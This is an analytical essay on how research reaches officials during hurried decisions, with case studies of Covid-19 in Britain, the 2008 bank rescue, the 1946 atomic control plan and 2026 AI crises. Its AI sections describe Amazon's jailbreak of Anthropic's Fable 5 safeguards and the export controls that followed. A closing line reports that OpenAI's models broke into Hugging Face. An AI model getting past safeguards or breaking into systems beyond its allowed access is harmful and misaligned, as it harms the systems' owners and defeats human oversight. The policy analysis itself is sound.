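Officials often get research from an intermediary. Haunschild, Williams and Bornmann, in *Does public policy and administration research influence governance?* (2025), traced citations from policy documents around the world to papers in 41 public administration journals. Governments produce many policy documents but seldom cite these papers. Think tanks produce fewer documents but cite the papers more often, which fits the idea that they turn academic work into recommendations officials can use.

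If a ministry adopts a think tank's proposal and cites only the think tank, a count of direct citations misses the research behind the proposal. Tracing the think tank's references would recover some of that influence. Think tanks also choose which studies to pass on, and the ideological think tanks that Furnas and colleagues examined made very different selections. An official who relies on one of these think tanks may never learn of other relevant research.

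Haunschild and colleagues also found that the share of papers cited in at least one policy document has fallen since 2005, when it peaked at 45%. They think the large increase in published papers is a more likely explanation than a loss of influence. Newer papers have also had less time to reach officials. Both factors would affect a count of citations to AI governance research, which is a young field.

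Some influence depends on people knowing each other. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) concludes that researchers need to do more than "translate" their findings into simpler language for policymakers, as they are often advised to do. They also have to build relationships and learn to work on the uneven ground between universities and government. The paper draws on two cases: the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set up to involve outside organisations in its work on AI safety, and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, which connects researchers with people in government. It recommends using existing official routes for bringing researchers into policymaking, which many academics may not know about.

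Two cases can show how relationships help, but they can't show whether a researcher with a clear summary and no contacts would have failed. Contacts may not be enough, since the well-connected advocate in the experiment by Camp and colleagues had no detectable effect on legislators.

### When the decision is hurried

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of influence. They miss advice that nobody wrote down, such as a phone call from a researcher to a minister's adviser, and they include studies that officials cited only to justify a choice they had already made.

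Public comment records probably miss more influence when officials are in a hurry. US agencies can skip the usual comment period if they find "good cause", for example in a public health emergency. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reviewed 128 major rules that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025 without first publishing a proposal. Agencies issued between two and ten of these in each year without a pandemic, but expedited 55 in response to COVID-19. Most of the 128 were interim final rules, which take effect at once. Agencies asked for comments on 99% of these, but only after publishing them. Such comments can improve a later version of the rule, but they cannot have informed the original decision. Any outside advice that informed it came by a route that the docket may not record.

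Some rules that skip the comment period are not responses to an emergency. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, objects to a White House memo that told agencies to use the good cause exemption to repeal regulations. GAO did not assess whether agencies' reasons for skipping comments were justified. Skipping comments has much the same effect on the record whether officials are short of time or want to avoid objections.

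The effect of haste on the second error is less clear. Staff with one night to draft an order have little time to look for studies that make it seem well founded, so they may cite fewer at first and add more weeks later, when a court or legislature asks for reasons. The invented figures below show how this could mislead someone who compared 100 unhurried decisions with 100 hurried ones using only documents written when the decisions were made.

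| Role of research in the decision | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced it, and officials cited it | 30 | 5 |
| Influenced it, but officials did not cite it | 10 | 25 |
| Did not influence it, but officials cited it | 30 | 10 |
| Played no part | 30 | 60 |

When decisions are hurried, the number with citations falls from 60 to 15, while the number that research influenced falls only from 40 to 30. There are also fewer misleading citations, but their share of all citations rises from half to two-thirds. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones. Still, it is reasonable to expect that the share of influence that goes unrecorded rises sharply as time runs out, because officials can take advice in a minute but need much longer to record its source.

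Interviews can recover some of what the documents miss. An official may remember who called on the night of the decision, and phone records or messages can confirm the call. But people forget, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate, because researchers want credit and officials want to seem well informed. Interviews are also poor at detecting conceptual use, in which research changes how officials think about a problem, because officials may not be aware of it.

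The record is even less complete for AI, because companies make many of the urgent decisions. A company that decides overnight whether to shut down a model has no docket and seldom has to publish its reasons. A search for citations would probably find nothing, even if the company had consulted researchers all night.

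## Expert advice in earlier crises

Hurried decisions usually become better documented after a disaster. Governments hold inquiries that can compel officials to hand over emails and answer questions under oath, and people who took part publish their own accounts. Such records exist for Britain's response to Covid-19, the rescue of American banks in 2008 and the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control in 1946.

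| | Covid-19, 2020 | Banks, 2008 | Atomic energy, 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared beforehand | An outdated plan for pandemic flu | A memo with four options | Several earlier proposals |
| Main thing nobody knew | How far the virus had spread | How large the banks' losses were | Whether the Soviet Union would accept any plan |
| Who carried the advice | Two chief advisers | The Treasury's own staff | Consultants, then a new negotiator |
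| What changed | Voluntary limits, then a lockdown a week later | The government invested in banks | The US made an offer, but no agreement followed |
| Still in dispute | How many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved | How much the memo helped | Whether the consultants' own plan could have succeeded |

### Covid-19 in Britain

Britain's 2011 pandemic plan was for flu, and officials virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived, according to a news report on the official inquiry's findings, *UK Government 'failed' public leading to more deaths, Covid-19 inquiry finds* (2024). Nobody had rehearsed mass testing or a lockdown. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that there were no guidelines on when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve (quoted in UnHerd, 2024).

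Most scientific advice reached ministers through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings together experts suited to a particular emergency. Baroness Hallett (2025), the inquiry's chair, recounts that SAGE first met about Covid-19 on 22 January 2020 and held 105 meetings over the next two years. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, took SAGE's conclusions to the prime minister, Boris Johnson.

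*SAGE 13 minutes* (2020) records that on 5 March 2020 SAGE asked modellers at Imperial College London to compare start times for different restrictions and report by the next day. On 9 March, Steven Riley of Imperial wrote a paper urging the government to abandon mitigation (slowing the epidemic without stopping it) and take intense measures such as a lockdown. Channel 4 News made the paper public that June in *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020). On 10 March, Riley's colleague Neil Ferguson emailed another paper on timing to Ben Warner, an adviser in Downing Street. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he would not have sent it if he had been satisfied that SAGE was passing on his views properly.

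Other senior advisers were more cautious. Pym's *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* reports that the attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how widely it was spreading. Britain had too few tests to measure the spread. BBC News reports that Vallance later admitted scientists had been wrong to think they could use restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections. More testing in February would probably have helped ministers more than another model, because the models depended on figures that nobody had.

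By 13 March, it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. On 16 March, the government asked people to limit their contact with others. The same day, Ferguson's team, the Imperial College Covid-19 response team, issued *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions to reduce Covid-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), now known as Report 9. The team had predicted about 500,000 deaths in Britain without intervention. It concluded that suppression, meaning driving infections down instead of merely slowing their growth, was "the only viable strategy at the current time" (quoted in GB News, *Covid lockdown scientist admitted major issue with policy*). SAGE discussed a lockdown of London on 18 March, and a mandatory national lockdown began on 23 March.

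The evidence that Report 9 caused the lockdown, as is often claimed, is mixed. Simmons reports in *The Covid Inquiry is exposing lockdown’s dodgy models* that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, told the inquiry that models had not played a big part, and that some of Warner's written evidence supports him. Both men had helped make the decision, so they are not neutral witnesses, but the dates fit their account. Riley and Ferguson had given their warnings a week before, and the new case figures came out before Report 9 did. The report may have made strict measures easier to justify, but ministers might well have tightened the rules without it.

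Politics also affected the research. John Edmunds, another modeller, told the inquiry that his group was slow to examine lockdowns in detail because he was not sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second volume of its report on political decisions, blames the government for not stating its aims clearly. The modellers delayed work that nobody had forbidden, a milder form of the problem Oliver describes, in which researchers produce what they think policymakers want.

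A week's delay can matter a great deal when infections are growing exponentially. If they double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by 2^(*t*/*d*). A week's delay therefore multiplies infections by about 2.6 if they double every five days, and by about 5 if they double every three. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". A leader who doesn't understand this may see a week spent gathering evidence as harmless caution.

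The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020. This number comes from modelling by Ferguson's group, which put the reduction at 48%. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticised the executive summary for saying that modelling had "established" the reduction. The regulator had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. Moving only the lockdown would presumably have saved fewer lives. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He replied that the academic paper behind the estimate had not made clear that the voluntary measures were moved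 too, and that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model.

Some scientists reject the inquiry's reasoning as well as its number. In their first response, *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson (2025), two long-standing critics of lockdown policy, say that the inquiry accepted faulty assumptions and did not adequately consider other explanations. The statisticians Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that deaths had peaked by 10 April 2020, earlier than policymakers expected. People who died of Covid-19 had usually caught it weeks before, so an early peak may mean that voluntary measures were already working when the lockdown began. That would make the lockdown itself less important, and it would fit the inquiry's own suggestion that earlier restrictions might have made a mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

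Others object to the cost. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) compares the restrictions with medical treatments, which the health service usually approves only if they cost less than about £30,000 per year of life saved. Subtracting recorded deaths from Imperial's prediction suggests that the response saved at most around 300,000 lives. If each of those people had ten years left to live, the usual limit would justify spending up to £90 billion, and the paper argues that any reasonable estimate of the true cost is much higher. This is a serious objection to the response as a whole, but a weaker objection to acting sooner, because a government that was going to impose a lockdown anyway might have paid less for a shorter one that started earlier.

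Cummings dismissed the inquiry's report as a mix of "coverups and rewriting history", according to BBC News (2025). Ministers who took office after the pandemic were more accepting, and the UK Government's formal response (2026) acknowledged mistakes and failures as well as successes.

Ministers knew much more by the autumn of 2020, but most still acted late. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the Welsh government was told on 5 October that it needed more restrictions, but waited until 23 October to begin a two-week lockdown. Northern Ireland's divided ministers chose four weeks of restrictions when their advisers wanted six. In England, the UK government imposed weak measures despite warnings, then ordered a second national lockdown on 5 November. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Missing facts explain much of the delay in early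 March, but much less of it in October, when advisers had given clear warnings and governments responded differently.

### The 2008 bank rescue

The US Treasury began preparing for a banking collapse several months before the worst of the crisis. An earlier plan for banks to help one another voluntarily had failed, partly because they could not agree on prices. The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, realised he could do little without legal powers and public money. Brookings (2018) recounts that in February 2008 he asked his staff to work on options with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Two of his advisers, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo called "Break the Glass", after fire alarms meant only for emergencies. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* reports that they and Paulson took it to the Federal Reserve's chair, Ben Bernanke, in April.

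The memo set out four options. The government could buy mortgage-related assets that banks were unable to sell, insure those assets, refinance homeowners' loans, or invest in the banks directly. Buying assets and investing in banks can have very different effects. Suppose a bank owes 95 and values its assets at 100, but they turn out to be worth only 92. If the government buys them for 92, the bank still owes 3 more than it has. The government could rescue the bank by paying 100, but taxpayers would bear the loss. If the government instead invests 8 in new shares, the bank has 5 more than it owes, and taxpayers own part of it.

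The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in mid-September 2008. The Treasury then asked Congress for $700 billion to buy illiquid assets, as Swagel (2009) recounts. Congress rejected the plan once before passing it in early October. Within two weeks, the Treasury announced that it would invest $250 billion in banks. Davis Polk's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008), which explained the change to the law firm's clients the next day, said the Treasury was using its "extraordinary discretion" under the new law. In November the Treasury dropped its plan to buy the assets, and it eventually invested in nearly 700 lenders.

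Officials also had to improvise. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, guaranteed new bank debt throughout the financial system. Brookings (2018) calls this step unprecedented and notes that more than 100 banks took part directly.

It is hard to say how much the memo helped. By the time asset purchases began to look too slow, Treasury staff had already thought about investing in banks, which must have saved some time. But the Treasury first chose the option it later dropped. It might also have invested in banks without the memo, since other G7 governments were taking coordinated action in October. Nor did the memo give the Treasury a lasting strategy. In April 2009, six months after the law passed, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which monitored the spending, was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was.

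The memo could not provide legal authority either. Paulson knew by February that he lacked it, but Congress gave it to him only after Lehman's failure had frightened enough of its members. This resembles Kingdon's account of policy windows. A later government may also use ideas prepared under an earlier one. Swagel reports that the Obama administration's programme against foreclosures, launched in March 2009, refined a proposal that Treasury staff had developed in October 2007.

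### The plan to control atomic energy

In January 1946, five months after the US dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee to develop a policy on international control of atomic energy. According to Atomic Archive's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the committee's chair, Dean Acheson, saw that its members had neither the time nor the skills for the job, so he called in a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the board. Its other members were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bombs, and three business leaders.

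The board finished its report within ten weeks of the committee's creation. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international authority should own the materials and plants needed to make atomic weapons. The consultants doubted that inspection alone would work, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also help to make bombs, and inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. If the authority alone could own such plants, a plant owned by anyone else would be a clear warning. The consultants could also draw on earlier proposals. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list four, beginning with the physicist Niels Bohr's in July 1944.

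Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes on 17 March. That same day, President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to lead the negotiations at the United Nations, according to OSTI's *International control*, an official history. The consultants had deliberately avoided the difficult questions of how to punish violations and whether a country could veto its own punishment. Baruch proposed specific penalties and insisted that no country should be able to veto them, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains.

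Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. It also wanted countries to abolish atomic weapons before setting up the authority, since the US could otherwise use its monopoly to pressure others during the talks. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Baruch's changes probably made agreement harder, but the original plan might have failed without them. The first Soviet objection was to something Baruch had added, but the second also applied to the consultants' plan, which would have let the US keep its bombs while the authority took shape. Good technical analysis could show how to control uranium, but it could not give either government a reason to trust the other. Dafoe fairly observes that the plan's fate depended on bargains and personalities, though the two governments' conflicting interests mattered at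 least as much as Baruch's personality.

The consultants might have done more to prepare for those bargains. In a foreword to the US Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Byrnes repeated their view that the report was "a place to begin", not a final plan. Leaving out enforcement may have helped them reach unanimous findings, but it left the hardest question to a negotiator who had not taken part in their discussions. Their work had some later influence, and Los Alamos National Laboratory sees a legacy of the 1946 proposals in modern nuclear safeguards. But the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on inspection, which the consultants had thought a poor means of control, according to a history from Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant.

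### Answers within days

The consultants had about two months, but officials in a crisis often need an answer within days. Researchers can help with a rapid evidence review, a shortened form of systematic review. In a full systematic review, they usually search several databases for every relevant study and have two people check the results, which can take a year or more. For a rapid review, they may search only one database, leave out older studies or have one person do the checking. Some research centres offer rapid reviews to officials, with deadlines of a few days or weeks.

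How much accuracy a rapid review loses depends on which studies it misses. Suppose an official asks whether warning labels stop people from following bad medical advice from a chatbot. A rapid review finds 14 studies, in which labels reduced such mistakes by 30% on average. A full review would have found six more, mostly unpublished, with an average reduction of 5%. The average over all 20 is 22.5%. The rapid review leads to the right decision if labels are worth requiring whenever they reduce mistakes by at least 20%, but to the wrong one if the threshold is 25%. A reviewer who knows the threshold can judge whether the missing studies are worth waiting for.

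A rapid review is of little use when the relevant studies don't exist. In March 2020, reviewers could have summarised what was known about handwashing and flu, but they could not have found a published study showing how many people in Britain had caught the new virus that week. Officials facing a new AI model may also lack relevant studies.

SAGE also had to answer officials' questions quickly, so its experience is useful even though it did more than review existing studies. Graham Medley, who co-chaired its modelling group, estimated that agreeing on a joint view delayed its advice by at most two days. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, unclear questions from government also caused delays. Some were vague, and others required more detail than the evidence could support, so scientists often had to clarify them before starting work. Departments also approached SAGE's sub-groups directly,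 sometimes with what one chair called "almost impossible timescales". Whitty thought that a central team of scientists and policymakers should have sorted the requests from early on. This would have reduced accuracy much less than rushing the analysis.

It is hard to tell from the inquiry's evidence how much the quick answers improved decisions, because the advisers seldom learnt how their answers were used. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the group on behaviour, said it was "almost entirely a matter of guesswork" which decisions SAGE's advice had affected. Advisers who never hear back also cannot learn which kinds of answer are useful. A rapid review service could avoid this by asking officials, before they see the answer, what they plan to do, and then recording what they decide.

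Speed may also reduce the range of advice. *Time frames* (Eijking, 2026) examines rapid response systems at the World Health Organization and the World Food Programme. Eijking argues that these systems favour large, uniform datasets over debate between experts and tend to recruit experts from inside the organisation, which speeds up the response but can weaken checks on overconfidence. His argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how often such systems make mistakes. Vallance acknowledged a similar risk in Britain, where organisers tended to choose scientists they already knew.

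### One message or open disagreement

After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, an official review by Deirdre Hine recommended that British ministers receive a unified statement of scientific advice. SAGE followed this recommendation in 2020 by recording a central view in its minutes, which usually left out minority opinions.

Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer during the pandemic, defended this approach on practical grounds in his evidence to the inquiry. He said a prime minister given several conflicting opinions would ask which one to listen to. The decision would then rest on one person's view instead of one that many experts had tested. The laboratory evidence on haste gives this argument some support, because people with little time leave much of the available information unread.

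*Policymaking During Crises* argues instead that open disagreement among a diverse group of advisers can improve their advice and make it harder for leaders to present political judgements as expert ones. British ministers often said in 2020 that they were following the science. If the public had known that scientists disagreed, ministers would have found this harder to say and would have had to explain why they preferred one course to another. Woolhouse, who sat on SAGE's modelling group, also thought that a single view gave ministers too few options and pushed them towards a particular decision.

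Defenders of SAGE deny that it silenced anyone. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) cites evidence from many participants that its discussions were robust. This answers the charge that SAGE suppressed dissent in its meetings, but ministers did not attend them. Whitty and Vallance tried to describe the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson, which did not help ministers who had only the minutes.

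Hearing dissent can also make it easier for a leader to delay. On 20 September 2020, Johnson met a group that included Heneghan and Anders Tegnell, the Swedish state epidemiologist, who both had doubts about strict restrictions. Johnson did not order a short lockdown in the following weeks, and the inquiry thinks one might have shortened or prevented the November lockdown. Nobody knows whether he would have acted sooner without the meeting. People who shared the dissenters' doubts would say he was right to listen.

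The inquiry largely sided with Van-Tam, but it recommended that future minutes give the group's level of confidence, explain the main uncertainties and offer ministers a range of options. Whitty agreed that SAGE should have been more disciplined from the beginning about stating its confidence.

These are sensible changes, but advisers should also explain why they disagree. In the earlier example of the regulator, restricting an AI model makes sense if the chance of serious harm is above 30%. Suppose a panel gives her a central estimate of 20%, while one member puts the chance at 60%. If that member has seen test results that the others have not, the regulator should ask for those results before deciding. If he has the same evidence and is just more pessimistic, she has less reason to depart from the panel's view. The panel could tell her which it is in one sentence, so she would not need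 to read the whole debate.

### Crises that nobody studies

Well-known crises are a biased sample. Suppose advisers warn governments about 100 possible disasters. Governments act on 50 of the warnings and prevent any harm. They ignore the other 50, and 20 of those disasters happen while 30 do not. A researcher who studied only the disasters would find that governments had ignored their advisers every time, although they had listened in half of the cases. The researcher would also miss the 30 false alarms, and would therefore overestimate how reliable the warnings were.

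The same bias can make preparation look more effective than it is. People remember "Break the Glass" because the crisis it anticipated came within months, while few people read emergency plans for crises that never came. Writers on AI may also choose the atomic case because they already think AI resembles nuclear weapons.

Luck also affects which decisions become famous. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged that all four UK governments took a risk in the second half of 2021, and that the result would have been disastrous if vaccines had worked less well or Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. Given what ministers knew, their decisions would have been no worse in that case, but they would probably have received much more attention.

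A fairer sample would include emergencies that ended quietly. Before Covid-19, British governments had mostly called on SAGE for short, limited emergencies. Researchers could review every occasion on which it met and compare its advice with what ministers did, including cases where the danger passed or the advice was wrong. They would have fewer documents, since quiet emergencies seldom lead to long reports, but they would learn more about how often governments follow expert advice and whether that advice helps.

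## Urgent AI decisions by governments and companies in 2026

In 2026, governments and companies made several hurried decisions about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The public record of these decisions is mostly company statements and news reports that quote unnamed officials. Unlike witnesses at the Covid-19 inquiry, these sources did not speak under oath, and many were in a dispute with one another at the time.

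### The order on frontier models

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) adds that major companies with early access warned of a threat to critical infrastructure. The evidence that alarmed officials therefore came mostly from Anthropic and from companies that had tried the model.

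Officials had some earlier work to draw on. Five leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, had proposed a period for the government to try out new models. But CAISI's staff did not necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced hacking expertise (Kahn 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The government had also given up a source of evidence in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded an order under which the Commerce Department was to collect developers' red-teaming results (Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

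Agencies spent weeks negotiating a new order. The draft invited companies to give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep its leading role in testing, while intelligence agencies wanted that role themselves. Companies reportedly received a draft late on 19 May (SiliconANGLE, 2026), two days before Trump was due to sign it. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the plan.

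*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the signing of Trump's AI executive order about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build AI models, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk says he spoke to Trump only after the decision and did not know what was in the order. According to Semafor, industry opponents also appealed to White House economic officials and the vice-president's staff.

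Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review would in effect become a licence, and that a later government could easily make it compulsory. Trump said he did not want to endanger the US lead over China. These are predictions about politics and competition, so better tests of Mythos would not have shown whether they were right.

The length of the review was a more technical question. A long review delays a company's product and could leave reviewers with a queue, since developers had recently released six models in three months. A short review is more likely to miss something. CAISI's experience of how long its tests take would have helped in choosing the length, but in public accounts the final figure came from bargaining. Trump signed the order on 2 June with a 30-day review period, which Sacks had secured, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

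Axios also credits Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary. He may have argued for this during the earlier negotiations, but his call on 21 May cannot be the reason, because the draft that leaked in May was already voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", so the government may have more than 30 days before the public gets the model. The order also requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests to decide which models count as frontier models for this purpose.

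The tests of Mythos probably explain why the government issued an order, since it had previously opposed most AI regulation. They explain much less about the order's contents. Neither the agencies' own assessments of Mythos nor the reason for choosing 90 days is public.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, but an emergency arose after ten days. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations to test those safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch.

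Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, also tested Fable 5. Its researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did that day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

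This account makes the warning sound almost accidental. However, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026). Legislators in the experiment by Camp and colleagues seemed wary of people who wanted something from them. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, which may have made its warning more persuasive.

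The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and offered no details of the threat. Sacks says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. At 5.21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the US. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

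In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Semafor's sources said officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic says the White House never raised this with the company. Good evidence that this had happened would make the government's haste much easier to defend.

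The government might have acted even without Amazon's finding. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos Preview, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, one of which they suspected of links to China. If the NSA was already close to securing the controls, Amazon's research may have affected the timing of the directive more than the decision to issue it.

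Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed Lutnick's decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Existing guidance gave reasons for caution. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three opinions, still on the bureau's website, which said that using software remotely is not an export. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, called the letter's legal basis "very shaky". One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive.

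### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic said that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

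Outside experts mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). She thought Amazon had asked the kind of questions that a system's defenders need to ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, said there was no evidence that Amazon had reached Mythos's distinctive abilities, such as searching a huge body of code for hours and then writing complete attacks (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*).

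These experts were not fully independent, since Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the report and Stamos works for an AI security start-up. But many of the other models were publicly available, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat Anthropic's comparison.

Officials could reply that a minor jailbreak is a warning of worse ones. Fable 5's safeguards were the main thing separating the public from the abilities of Mythos 5, so a hole in them might mean that they were weak in general. How strong a warning it is depends on how often good safeguards have minor holes. In an invented example, officials think there is a 10% chance that the safeguards are weak. If they are, testers will find a minor jailbreak within three days 90% of the time. If strong safeguards also have a 60% chance of producing one, the finding raises the probability that they are weak only to 14%:

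(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

If strong safeguards allowed a jailbreak only 10% of the time, the probability that the safeguards were weak would rise to 50%. Many AI security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way, which suggests that Amazon's finding was weak evidence about the safeguards as a whole. The finding could still justify a restriction if the possible harm was large enough.

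The most useful research at this point would have been a quick, inexpensive test of Amazon's questions on other models, to see whether Fable 5 provided anything they did not. Anthropic had already made a comparison of this kind by the evening of 12 June. An official later said that the government had run its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), but it is unclear whether it ran them before sending the letter or included other models. Officials set the 90-minute deadline themselves, so unless they knew of an attack in progress, they could probably have spent a day making this comparison.

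### CAISI's tests and the end of the controls

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by 14 June. Talks stalled two days later, but on 26 June the government let a group of US organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. CAISI was well placed to judge the change because it had been testing Anthropic's systems since before September 2025, when *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described the work.

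Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and that this led to further fixes. Both statements could be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still fail to stop one known technique. But if CAISI did think the original safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the government needed to take the models away from everyone.

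Some evidence suggests that the tests affected the outcome. The official said agency heads approved the changes one by one before the models returned. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder with technical expertise, reviewed the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

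There are also signs of a settlement. Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. None of them depends on a test result. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) thinks the department "strong-armed" the company into changing its safety measures. Two weeks before the controls ended, Stamos was advising officials to claim Anthropic's small changes as a victory and lift the ban.

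The tests probably improved the classifier, if the official is right that Anthropic made further fixes after the agencies rejected its first attempt. There is a weaker case that the tests decided whether the models came back. If the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, blocking it hardly reduced the danger, and the tests mainly gave both sides a respectable way to end the dispute. The government has not published the test results or any pass mark set beforehand, which together would help show whether the tests decided the outcome.

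### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives that would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, cites the break-in as a reason for the bill.

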